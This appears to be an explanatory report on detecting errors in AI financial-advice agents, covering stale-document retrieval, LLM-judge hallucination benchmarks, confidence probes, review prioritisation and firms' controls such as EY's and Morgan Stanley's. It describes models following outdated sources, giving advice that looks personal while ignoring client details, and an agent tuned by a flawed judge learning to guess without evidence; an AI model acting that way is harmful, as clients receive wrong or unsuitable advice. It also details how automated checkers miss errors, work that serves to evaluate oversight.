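Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict of "supported" does not mean the source is correct. If the search returned the old page, FinGround would therefore pass the outdated £40,000 pension limit and add a citation.

Search systems easily confuse two versions of a rule. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well because they share nearly all their words. An earlier system cited in the paper, which tracks versions, answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

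A model that knows the current rule may still follow an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policies. They gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without help. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. The researchers did not test financial rules, but tax limits change in much the same way.

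Adding dates to the documents made little difference. Larger models did far better with an explicit statement of when the old guidance had stopped applying. With that information in a small table, two large models switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A firm could therefore label its old page "applies to tax years 2016-17 to 2022-23" instead of relying on the date of publication.

FinGround's labels record the document, section and page, but the paper mentions no field for the period in which a rule applies. When two sources conflict, the system gives priority to the more recent filing and flags the conflict. This works when a later filing has corrected a company's accounts. It would not help if the search returned only the old page, and it could select the wrong rule if the firm had already added next year's.

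### Grounded claims in unsuitable advice

Suppose the agent tells the client that she has £22,000 of allowance left, that the tax year ends on 5 April and that she should pay in the full amount. FinGround could check the first two statements. The third is a recommendation, which fits none of the six claim types. The agent could cite a source for every factual statement and still overlook her plan to buy a flat.

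In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) show how advice can look personal while ignoring most of a client's circumstances. They asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then measured which client details best predicted the recommendations. In most of the models, the recommendations depended mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and very little on income. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the details more evenly.

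A client's stated risk tolerance is a poor substitute for the other information in the file. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) points out that a question about risk measures a client's willingness to take it, while age, income and wealth affect the capacity to take it. The client in the pension example might be comfortable with risk and still need the £22,000 for her deposit. The agent could truthfully cite her answer about risk as a reason for its recommendation, and that statement would pass a claim-by-claim check.

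Ross and Lo tested which inputs changed the advice, and a firm could do the same on a small scale. A reviewer could remove the planned flat purchase from a copy of her file and run the agent again. If the agent still recommended paying in the full £22,000, the plan probably had little effect on the original advice.

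## Which errors an AI checker misses: tests on company filings

FinGround needs a library of formulas, a trained detector and several searches for each answer. A simpler and common safeguard is to give a second large language model (LLM) the question, the source documents and the agent's answer, and ask it whether the documents support the answer. This second model, called an LLM judge, needs no special training. A firm can place it between the agent and the client, so that a flagged answer goes to human review or back to the agent for another attempt.

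In the pension example, the judge would receive the page with the £60,000 allowance, the two payments from the client's file and the draft reply. It should reject a reply of £34,000, which ignores the employer's £12,000, and pass a reply of £22,000. A judge can miss a hallucination or raise a false alarm about a correct answer, so a test has to measure both errors.

### The PHANTOM benchmark

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard test set, for detectors that check answers about American company filings. The researchers began with passages of roughly 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from four kinds of filing, including annual reports. For each question about a passage, the model Llama-3.3-70B wrote one faithful answer and one hallucinated answer, and experts checked some of them. The researchers then surrounded the passage with other text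 from real filings to make a text of between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. In the longest texts, the detector has to find the evidence in more than 20,000 words.

On PHANTOM, models without special training were poor at detecting hallucinations, and they got worse as the documents grew longer. But the benchmark covers a narrow range of errors, so a single score is weak evidence of how well a model detects other kinds. PHANTOM reports that 81.3% of its hallucinations misrepresent the source, 17.9% add something unverifiable and only 0.8% contradict the source.

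### Miss rates for nine types of error

In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) asked a model to write nine false answers to each of 454 PHANTOM questions, one for each of nine types of error. A separate verification step confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,086 usable examples were hallucinations. In the rest, the model had failed to produce the intended error.

Their judge correctly decided whether an answer was a hallucination in 80.2% of the examples, but it named the type correctly only 44.7% of the time. The type matters to a firm because it affects the remedy. Part of the low score comes from the set-up, however. The judge never correctly identified instruction drift or reasoning hallucination, probably because its prompt did not list them. These two types made up 23% of the hallucinations.

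The judge missed about 22% of all the hallucinations, with large differences between types.

| Type of error | Confirmed hallucinations | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-style (like the benchmark's own) | 301 | 46.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 400 | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Entity (such as a wrong name) | 357 | 17.6% |
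| Temporal (such as a wrong period) | 441 | 11.1% |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8% |
| Regulatory (such as an invented rule) | 452 | 5.3% |

The low miss rate for invented rules is encouraging, because Saturn found a number of such rules in chatbots' answers. But a firm that tested its judge only with altered figures would expect it to miss about one in fifteen hallucinations, even though it might miss more than one in three reasoning errors.

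### Why the judge missed large departures from the truth

Chen, Zhu and Wang found that in seven of the nine types of hallucination, those the judge missed tended to differ more from the correct answer, or from the filing, than those it caught. In five of the seven, the difference remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. One might expect the opposite, since a wholly rewritten answer seems easier to catch than one with a single changed word.

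The study does not establish the cause. A likely cause is that a changed name or number leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the judge can compare it with one line of the filing and detect the conflict. An answer that differs more from the filing may make a point the filing doesn't cover, so no line contradicts it. Some of the apparent misses may also be labeling mistakes, because a loosely worded answer is harder to verify than a changed figure.

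"Small" here refers to the number of words changed, not the amount of money. Changing £22,000 to £12,000 is as small an edit as changing it to £21,900. The finding is therefore compatible with FinGround's difficulty with nearly correct figures.

The length of the filing made no clear difference to the judge, which missed between 19% and 24% of hallucinations in both short and long texts. This conflicts with PHANTOM's original results and with *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested six detectors and found that all of them did worse on long documents. A firm would be unwise to assume that a checker works as well on long filings as on short ones.

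### Detecting hallucinations by counting words

Chen, Zhu and Wang also compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without running a detector. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words, without checking the filings, would catch about three-quarters of the hallucinations and pass about three-quarters of the faithful answers.

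The comparison doesn't prove that any detector uses this shortcut, but a good score on PHANTOM can't rule it out. A detector that relied on length would be useless for the pension question, because "£22,000" and "£32,000" are equally long.

The same flaw affects HaluEval, a widely used general benchmark. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a rule that picks the shortest answer scored 95.9 out of 100 on the benchmark. People wrote HaluEval's correct answers and a model wrote the false ones, so a detector can also separate them by style.

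Researchers disagree about whether length is a useful clue outside such tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers also tend to be longer when a model answers freely, and that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors. *PARALLAX* (2026), which examined detectors that read a model's internal signals, found that a check of the answers' wording alone accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores on benchmarks that supply ready-made answers. The same check did no better than chance when models had written their own answers.

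Tests on planted errors can also overstate how well a judge performs. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran an LLM judge on HaluEval, whose errors a model had produced on request, and on three sets of errors that models had made unprompted. The judge's F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) was 82.5% on the planted errors and 62% to 69% on the natural ones. A detector trained on examples from each set had an F1 of 99.6% on the planted errors and about 67% on the two natural sets tested. The nine types of error in the November study are all planted, so a judge might well miss more of an agent's real mistakes than the study suggests.

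### The two-stage detector

Chen, Zhu and Wang then rewrote the prompt so that the judge first decides whether an answer is a hallucination and chooses a type only if it is. Accuracy rose to 95.6% for detecting hallucinations and 56.1% for naming the type. The gains in naming were uneven. The judge recognised 446 of the 452 regulatory errors, but only 64 of the 400 reasoning errors and 34 of the 396 cases of instruction drift.

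There are three reasons to doubt that a firm would see 95.6% in practice. The most serious is that the prompt has the judge compare the answer with the question, the filing and the correct answer, and a live system doesn't have the correct answer. The paper gives no score for the new prompt without it, so the improvement may come more from the correct answer than from the two stages. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang et al., 2026) found that models were much better at detecting false financial news when they had a text to compare it with, and that their verdicts became unstable when they didn't. The two-stage prompt could still be useful before launch, when a firm tests its agent on questions whose answers it knows.

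The test set also contains few correct answers. Because 3,654 of the 4,086 examples are hallucinations, a program that always answered "hallucinated" would score 89%, well above the original judge's 80.2%. The only faithful answers are the 430 or so in which the model failed to produce an error, and these may not resemble the answers an agent normally gives. The paper reports no false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 95.6% means about 180 mistakes, and any number of these could be false alarms, so the checker could have wrongly flagged anywhere from zero to 42% of the faithful answers. PHANTOM supplies a faithful answer to every question, so the researchers could have measured this rate directly.

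Finally, they designed the new prompt after studying the judge's mistakes on these examples, then tested it on the same ones. They acknowledge that it still needs a test on fresh data.

### Conversations and refusals: K-FinHallu

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a more balanced test. It has 808 Korean conversations about loans, insurance and other financial matters, half of them faithful. Each runs for up to eight turns, and the judge sees the earlier turns along with ten retrieved passages. The earlier turns matter because a client may ask "and how much of that is left?", which only makes sense in light of an earlier reply. Two models planted the errors by changing a few words, and people reviewed every conversation in the test.

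Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, with an F1 of 86.0%, ahead of GPT-5 with 82.3%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The smallest Llama model caught 95.8% of the hallucinations, but it also flagged so many correct answers that only 52.0% of its flags were right, compared with 50% if it had flagged every answer.

The judges were weakest on refusals. An agent should decline to answer when its documents lack the evidence, and K-FinHallu counts it as an error if the agent answers anyway or declines when the evidence is there. Seven of the twelve models judged fewer than half of the refusals correctly. The commercial models could spot unnecessary refusals but often marked justified ones as errors. A firm that used such a judge to tune its agent could teach the agent to guess when the evidence is missing.

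Cho and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar conversations with explanations of the right verdicts. It correctly classified 75.0% of the refusals and 89.6% of the test answers, compared with 85.5% of the test answers for GPT-5. However, GPT-4o had planted the errors in Qwen3-8B's training data and many of those in the test, so Qwen3-8B may partly have learned to recognize how GPT-4o plants errors.

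The paper includes rare data from a live service, a Korean financial chatbot. Assessors reviewed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960. Experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, from which the researchers estimate that 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinated, counting unnecessary refusals. Of the 224, 73 contained invented details, 65 answered a question that the documents could not settle and only 22 had a wrong number, so a judge that caught only numerical errors would have found about a tenth of the confirmed hallucinations.

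### When structured data misleads the judge

An advice agent often works with database records as well as documents, and the records may be wrong. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested how detectors perform when this happens. Their benchmark, FinReflectKG-HalluBench, has 755 question-answer pairs about the annual reports of 57 large American companies. Human reviewers labelled 513 answers as grounded and 242 as hallucinated.

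Each detector checked every answer twice, once with only the text of the report and once with the text plus a set of short structured records. A record might be that Procter & Gamble forecast 4% for the 2024 financial year. A language model had extracted these records from the reports, and nobody had checked them by hand.

In the table, F1 measures how well a detector identifies grounded answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely its verdicts match the truth for both grounded and ungrounded answers. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

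| Detector | F1, text only | F1, with records | MCC, text only | MCC, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Similarity of wording and meaning | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Always "grounded" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The records lowered the two judges' MCC by 59% and 68%. Their F1 scores show little harm, but with the records they were about the same as the 0.81 a program would get by always answering "grounded", since 68% of the answers are grounded. The records changed the Qwen judge's verdict on 113 answers, from wrong to right on 20 and from right to wrong on 93.

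Kumar and colleagues report that the judges tended to follow the records even where the text contradicted them, and that the most common fault in the records was a wrong period. In the pension case, a database entry that listed last year's £40,000 of contributions under this year could mislead a judge in the same way. The method that compares each line of the text with the answer was less affected by faulty records, but it was worse at detecting errors to begin with.

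### What to ask about a detector's score

Before a firm relies on a detector, it should check how well giving the same verdict every time, or using a simple word count, would score on the same test. If either score is close to the advertised figure, that figure is little evidence that the detector can recognize errors.

It should also ask for the false-alarm rate and apply that rate to its own mix of answers. On K-FinHallu, where half the answers are hallucinated, 88% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's flags were right. The model caught 84% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 11% of the faithful answers. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated, and both rates stay the same. The model would catch 42 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 106 faithful answers, so only 28% of its flags would be right. With so many false alarms, reviewers may start to approve flagged answers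 without checking them carefully.

A checker's measured score also depends on where the labels come from. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that one LLM judge had an F1 of 92.9% against labels from a similar judge, but only 69.2% against human labels.

Scores from different tests can't show which of two detectors is better. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) show that a single prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence. A fair comparison requires both detectors to check the same answers, with the same inputs they would have in actual use.

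The best answers for testing an AI judge are the firm's own, including correct ones and justified refusals, labeled by people who know the rules. But if 5% of an agent's answers are hallucinated, reviewers would have to label about 600 answers to find 30 hallucinations. If the judge missed six of those 30, its measured miss rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The sample would be far too small to give separate rates for nine types of error.

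## Finding confident errors and choosing what people review

The checkers described so far compare an answer with source documents. But a firm may have no document that settles a question, or its agent may produce far more answers than its staff can read. In either case, estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong lets reviewers start with the most suspicious ones. The model itself can supply several of these estimates, but they are least reliable for confident errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats every time someone asks the same question.

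### Signals from the model itself

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest signal is the average or lowest probability among the tokens it chose. If the model gave "22" a probability of only 40% when it wrote "£22,000", the figure may be a guess. But a low probability can also mean that the model could have worded the sentence differently. Getting these probabilities takes no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway, but *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial models do not return them.

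A firm can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. This self-assessment, known as P(True), compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False":

P(True) = *p*(True) / (*p*(True) + *p*(False))

It costs one more pass through the model, over a prompt that repeats the question, the documents and the answer.

To measure agreement, the firm asks the model the same question *k* more times. Agreement is the share of these repeats, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, that match the original answer, *a*₀:

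*c* = (1/*k*) × Σ match(*a*ᵢ, *a*₀)

Here match is 1 if two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent tells the pension client that she has £22,000 of allowance left. If six of eight repeats give the same figure and two give £34,000, agreement is 6/8, or 0.75. This check requires the agent to generate eight answers in addition to the original.

Matching is harder in free text, because "you can pay in another £22,000" and "£22,000 of your allowance is left" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning first. In the version described in *HalluScan* (2026), a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, the semantic entropy is:

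*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

With natural logarithms, six answers with one meaning and two with another give an entropy of 0.56. Eight different meanings give 2.08, and eight answers with the same meaning give 0, even if they are all wrong. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) rates the method as highly competitive but says it requires a lot of computation. A version that needs less, from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), estimates the entropy from the model's internal activations without repeating the question. Since it estimates the same quantity, it will probably also tend to miss mistakes that the model always repeats.

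Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations from answers already marked right or wrong. One common design takes the activations *h*ₜ at a single layer, averages them over the *n* tokens of the answer and computes a weighted sum:

*h̄* = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*ₜ

*m* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the probe learns to predict correct answers, a low score suggests that the answer may be wrong.

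| Signal | Extra cost per answer | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | A model that returns them |
| P(True) | One more pass through the model | Probabilities for "True" and "False" |
| Agreement | Eight more answers, if *k* = 8 | The answers alone |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and comparisons of meaning | The answers and a second model |
| Probe | One short calculation | The model's activations and a set of marked answers |

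### Why models repeat the same mistake

Measuring agreement between repeated answers can reveal errors when a model doesn't know the answer and guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. But an agent that retrieves the outdated £40,000 pension limit may retrieve it every time, and all eight repeats will then give the same wrong answer of £2,000.

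Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Among models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly.

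The study compared detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for consistent ones.

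Step-by-step reasoning can make agreement between repeated answers less informative too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the models were wrong much less often, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar pattern on the American law school admission test, where leading models made few errors but usually repeated them in all five attempts.

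High agreement can therefore be badly misleading on difficult questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 GPT-4.1 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with three Claude models, the error rate ranged from 20% to 43%.

Asking a second company's model may not solve the problem. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options.

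### Wang's test of confident errors

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether a probe can find confident errors that simpler signals miss. Wang ran three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA and TAT-QA, two of the question sets used to test FinGround. Each model received an excerpt from a company filing, reasoned step by step and gave a number. A program marked the number correct if it was within 2% of the expected answer, treating forms such as 0.25 and 25% as equal. The model then answered eight more times, and Wang called the original answer confident if all eight repeats matched it.

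The table covers about 6,100 FinQA questions per model. The last two columns show how well each method separated correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. The output signals are P(True) and three measures based on token probabilities.

| Model | Correct answers | Unanimous and wrong | Share of all errors that were unanimous | AUROC, best output signal | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 19% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
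| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 5% | 13% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 14% | 44% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Between 5% and 19% of all FinQA answers were unanimous and wrong. Qwen3-8B gave unanimous answers to 82% of the questions, and a firm that reviewed only the remaining answers would miss 62% of Qwen's errors. The same policy would miss only 13% of Llama's errors, because Llama was unanimous on just 36% of the questions. Across all FinQA answers, agreement detected errors better than the probe for Llama (AUROC of 0.82 against 0.76) but much worse for Qwen (0.65 against 0.79). A firm should measure how often its own model is unanimous and wrong before it relies on agreement.

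Across both question sets, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77 on unanimous answers, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output signal. The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker because each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors there, and the probe's lead could be due to chance for two of the three models.

The probe's scores should also be compared with a stricter baseline than 0.5. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still scored 0.625. Because that copy had learned nothing, the probe could only have used surface features of the text. Llama's 0.70 is less than 0.08 above that baseline, although Wang measured the baseline on all the answers in an 800-question pilot, not just the unanimous ones.

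The probe may partly be detecting how difficult the question is. A probe that read the activations before the model wrote any of its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the unanimous FinQA answers. With a probe like this, a firm could send a question straight to an adviser instead of generating an answer and checking it.

Wang also sorted the confident errors on FinQA by type. The table compares the probe with a classifier that combines all the output signals.

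| Type of error | Share of confident errors | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (right inputs, wrong result) | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection (a necessary input is missing) | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign (a rise reported as a fall) | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Abstention (no answer given) | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |
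| Scale (wrong by a power of ten) | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

The probe's advantage was largest for computation and sign errors. Recalculation, as in FinGround, can also catch these if the checker has the right formula, so a probe may be most useful for questions that the firm's formulas don't cover. Computation errors were a larger share in Wang's study than in the FinVerify study, where most wrong answers came from missing or wrong data. One likely reason is that Wang gave each model the relevant excerpt.

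Wang did not test outdated sources. A correct subtraction from an old limit may produce much the same activations as any other correct subtraction.

### Reviewing 200 of 1,000 answers

Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA, and reviewers have time to check 200 answers. At the accuracy Wang measured, about 301 answers would be wrong, and about 186 of those would be confident errors. The table shows how many errors the reviewers would find if they used each signal in turn to pick the 200 most suspicious answers and recognised every error among them.

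| How the firm chooses 200 answers | Share of errors found | Errors found | Errors left among the other 800 | Confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 60 | 241 | 37 |
| P(True) | 37% | 111 | 190 | 43 |
| Combined output signals | 38% | 114 | 187 | 47 |
| Probe | 45% | 135 | 166 | 74 |

The probe finds 24 more errors than P(True) for the same amount of review, and most of its advantage comes from confident errors. About 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 101 errors, because reviewers who check 200 answers can't find more than 200 errors.

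Each additional batch of reviews finds fewer errors. Wang's results imply that the first 100 reviews would find about 81 errors, the next 100 about 54 and the third 100 about 39. Random selection would find about 30 in each batch.

The gain also depends on the model. With 20% of answers reviewed, the probe found 44% of Gemma's errors, compared with 32% for P(True). For Llama, it found 38%, the same as the combined output signals and only two percentage points more than P(True).

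A firm is unlikely to let an agent that is wrong 30% of the time answer clients. With a more accurate agent, most flagged answers would be correct, as with an LLM judge. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the probe separated wrong answers from correct ones equally well, the same cut-off would flag about 22 errors and 88 correct answers.

The firm should also have reviewers check a small random sample of the answers that the probe ranks as safe. Otherwise it cannot estimate how many errors it is missing.

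### Other tasks, larger models and free text

Wang's probes did not transfer well between datasets. When a probe was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals available for the new task. This happened even though the questions in both datasets are about numbers in company reports, so a probe trained on either would be a poor choice for questions about pensions. A firm would have to grade a set of its own agent's answers and train a new probe on them.

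The probe also needs the model's activations, which a firm can read if it runs the model itself but not if it uses a commercial model through the provider's service. Wang tested only small models and numerical answers, and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

Some evidence comes from a larger model and free text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and references in long answers. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also made small changes to the model scored 0.90. When it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, it caught 72% of the invented ones.

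The researchers consider this too unreliable for practical use. In a separate test on short factual questions, they stopped the model whenever a probe flagged a possible hallucination. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes also target invented details, not false links between real ones, such as an agent attributing the employer's £12,000 to the client.

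A firm that uses a commercial model can run a probe on a different model. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had open models read the documents, the question and the finished answer, then trained probes on those models' activations. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.89 on 2,700 free-text responses from six older models, including GPT-4. The same open models scored only 0.42 to 0.73 when asked directly whether part of a response was unsupported, so their activations contained useful information that was missing from their answers. Like FinGround, this method would probably miss an outdated rule.

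Reading a second model's activations can also help detect confident errors. Tan and colleagues found that a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's activations detected consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B better than a probe on Qwen's own activations did, with scores of 0.87 and 0.83 respectively.

In Pinocchio, Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to predict from the question and answer whether the answer is correct. It needs neither source documents nor the answering model's activations. The training data was 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The trained model scored 0.86 on new questions, compared with 0.61 for the answering models' own stated confidence. It scored 0.80 on GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training.

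Some of this success comes from recognising hard questions. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the score fell to 0.73. Their example for finance uses general maths and science questions, so a firm would have to test the system on its own questions. They recommend starting with a sample of marked answers, and found that about 100 were enough to correct the probabilities for an unfamiliar model.

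About half of the answers in the Pinocchio test were wrong. Even with good rankings, reviewers would have had to check 79% of all the answers to raise overall accuracy to 95%.

It is also unclear how much activations add to the other signals a firm can observe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector that used the wording of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Adding activations raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, because the identifiers alone were almost enough to spot the errors. But the output signals in Wang's test did not include the wording of the question or answer, so a fuller comparison might reduce the probe's lead on FinQA.

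### Which errors are worth a reviewer's time

The choice of which answers to review should depend on how much an error would cost as well as how likely it is. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of containing an error that would cost the client £50. Another has a 20% chance of overlooking an employer's contribution, which would cost the client £4,800 in tax. The expected losses are £30 and £960, so a reviewer with time for only one should check the second.

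Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score that also takes account of how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how long the review would take:

Review value = (risk × ease of correction × severity) / cost of review

A simulation compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value, using 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them with planted errors. With 144 reviews, both methods selected almost only wrong answers. However, the evidence was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

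However, the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed was 12 percentage points higher under the new ranking, because some of the most serious errors were hard to correct. In one run, none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a claim applied was selected for review. An advice agent would make this kind of error if it told every client that they could carry forward unused pension allowance.

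The simulation counted no benefit from blocking an answer that a reviewer couldn't correct. An advice firm can withhold such an answer and have an adviser call the client, so it should probably give more weight to severity and less to ease of correction. Park and colleagues set severity and ease of correction by type of error and assumed every review took the same effort. A firm could replace these assumptions with its own records of losses and review times.

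A system can ration automated checks in a similar way before a person reviews anything. In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026), of the financial data company PitchBook, trained a program to choose one of three options for each FinQA answer: no check, a quick check for obvious mistakes, or a fresh solution to compare with the original. The program bases its choice on features such as the length of the question, the size of the table and the model's stated confidence, so it does not need activations.

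Across six models, this selective checking gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than treating every answer alike. In some cases it was at least as accurate as the check that used the most computation, while using less, possibly because that check sometimes changed correct answers. Every model gave some wrong answers that neither check could correct.

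## How financial firms combine testing, rules and human review

Every checking method described so far misses some errors, and none reliably detects unsuitable advice. Firms therefore combine automatic checks with tests before and after release, fixed rules on what an agent may recommend, and review by staff. They have published a good deal about these controls but much less about how many errors still get through.

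### EY's proposed process

EY, a global accounting organisation, uses language models in audit, tax and consulting. Shoeibi and colleagues, who work on AI risk and deployment there, place checks before, during and after the model writes its answer.

| Stage | Control | How it would apply to the pension question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the country and period, and require evidence | UK rules for 2026-27 |
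| Retrieval | Check that documents are current and remove duplicates | Exclude the page with the £40,000 limit |
| Writing | Restrict the answer's format and use tools for arithmetic | A calculator subtracts £38,000 from £60,000 |
| Verification | Compare each claim with evidence and require a citation | Reject a total that omits the employer's £12,000 |
| Confidence | Withhold answers that score below a threshold | Decline if repeated answers disagree |
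| Human review | Send failed outputs to a qualified person | An adviser checks the contributions |

How the system handles a failed output depends on why it failed. If one phrase lacks support, the system can replace it with text from a source. If nothing supports the answer, the system searches again and writes a new answer. If it still can't find an authoritative source for a claim, it should withhold the answer and send the case to a person. A chatbot for general questions might instead tell the user that it doesn't have enough information.

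The paper recommends tracking unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs, the share of answers with sources, how often the system declines to answer, and the time taken to review and correct flagged outputs. Its example targets are fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs for audit, up to five for tax and up to ten for consulting. Audit teams would have 24 hours to correct an error, and a person would review flagged tax outputs within 12 hours.

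The paper labels these targets "hypothetical" and reports no results. It describes a "proposed target state" and recommends making sure, in the first 30 days, that every factual answer has a source. It is therefore better evidence of what EY's specialists think a firm should do than of how well EY's own systems work.

The targets are also hard to meet. In the test of investment memos by Luo and colleagues, at least 370 of every 1,000 memos contained a claim that company documents contradicted. Those memos were much longer than most answers to clients, but that rate is still far above the audit target of fewer than one output in 1,000 with an unsupported claim. Even if reviewers found no unsupported claims, they would need to check about 3,000 outputs to be 95% confident that a system meets that target.

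Shoeibi and colleagues acknowledge that human checking does not scale to a large organisation, so they reserve it for high-stakes outputs and those that fail automatic checks. Under EY's process, a low-stakes answer with an error that the automatic checks miss would therefore go out without human review. In Chen, Zhu and Wang's test, the LLM judge missed about 22% of hallucinations.

The paper sums up its approach as "if it isn't sourced, it isn't shipped". That rule would not stop unsuitable advice, which does not fall under any of the paper's eight types of hallucination.

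### Morgan Stanley's tools for advisers

The American bank Morgan Stanley started with a tool that only its staff could use. Fortune (2023) reported a trial with 300 advisers in March 2023, and The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice* reported that the bank had tested the tool with 1,000 advisers by its launch that September. The assistant answers advisers' questions from a library of about 100,000 documents. If a client consents to being recorded, a second tool, Debrief, turns recordings of their meetings into notes, a list of actions and a draft follow-up email.

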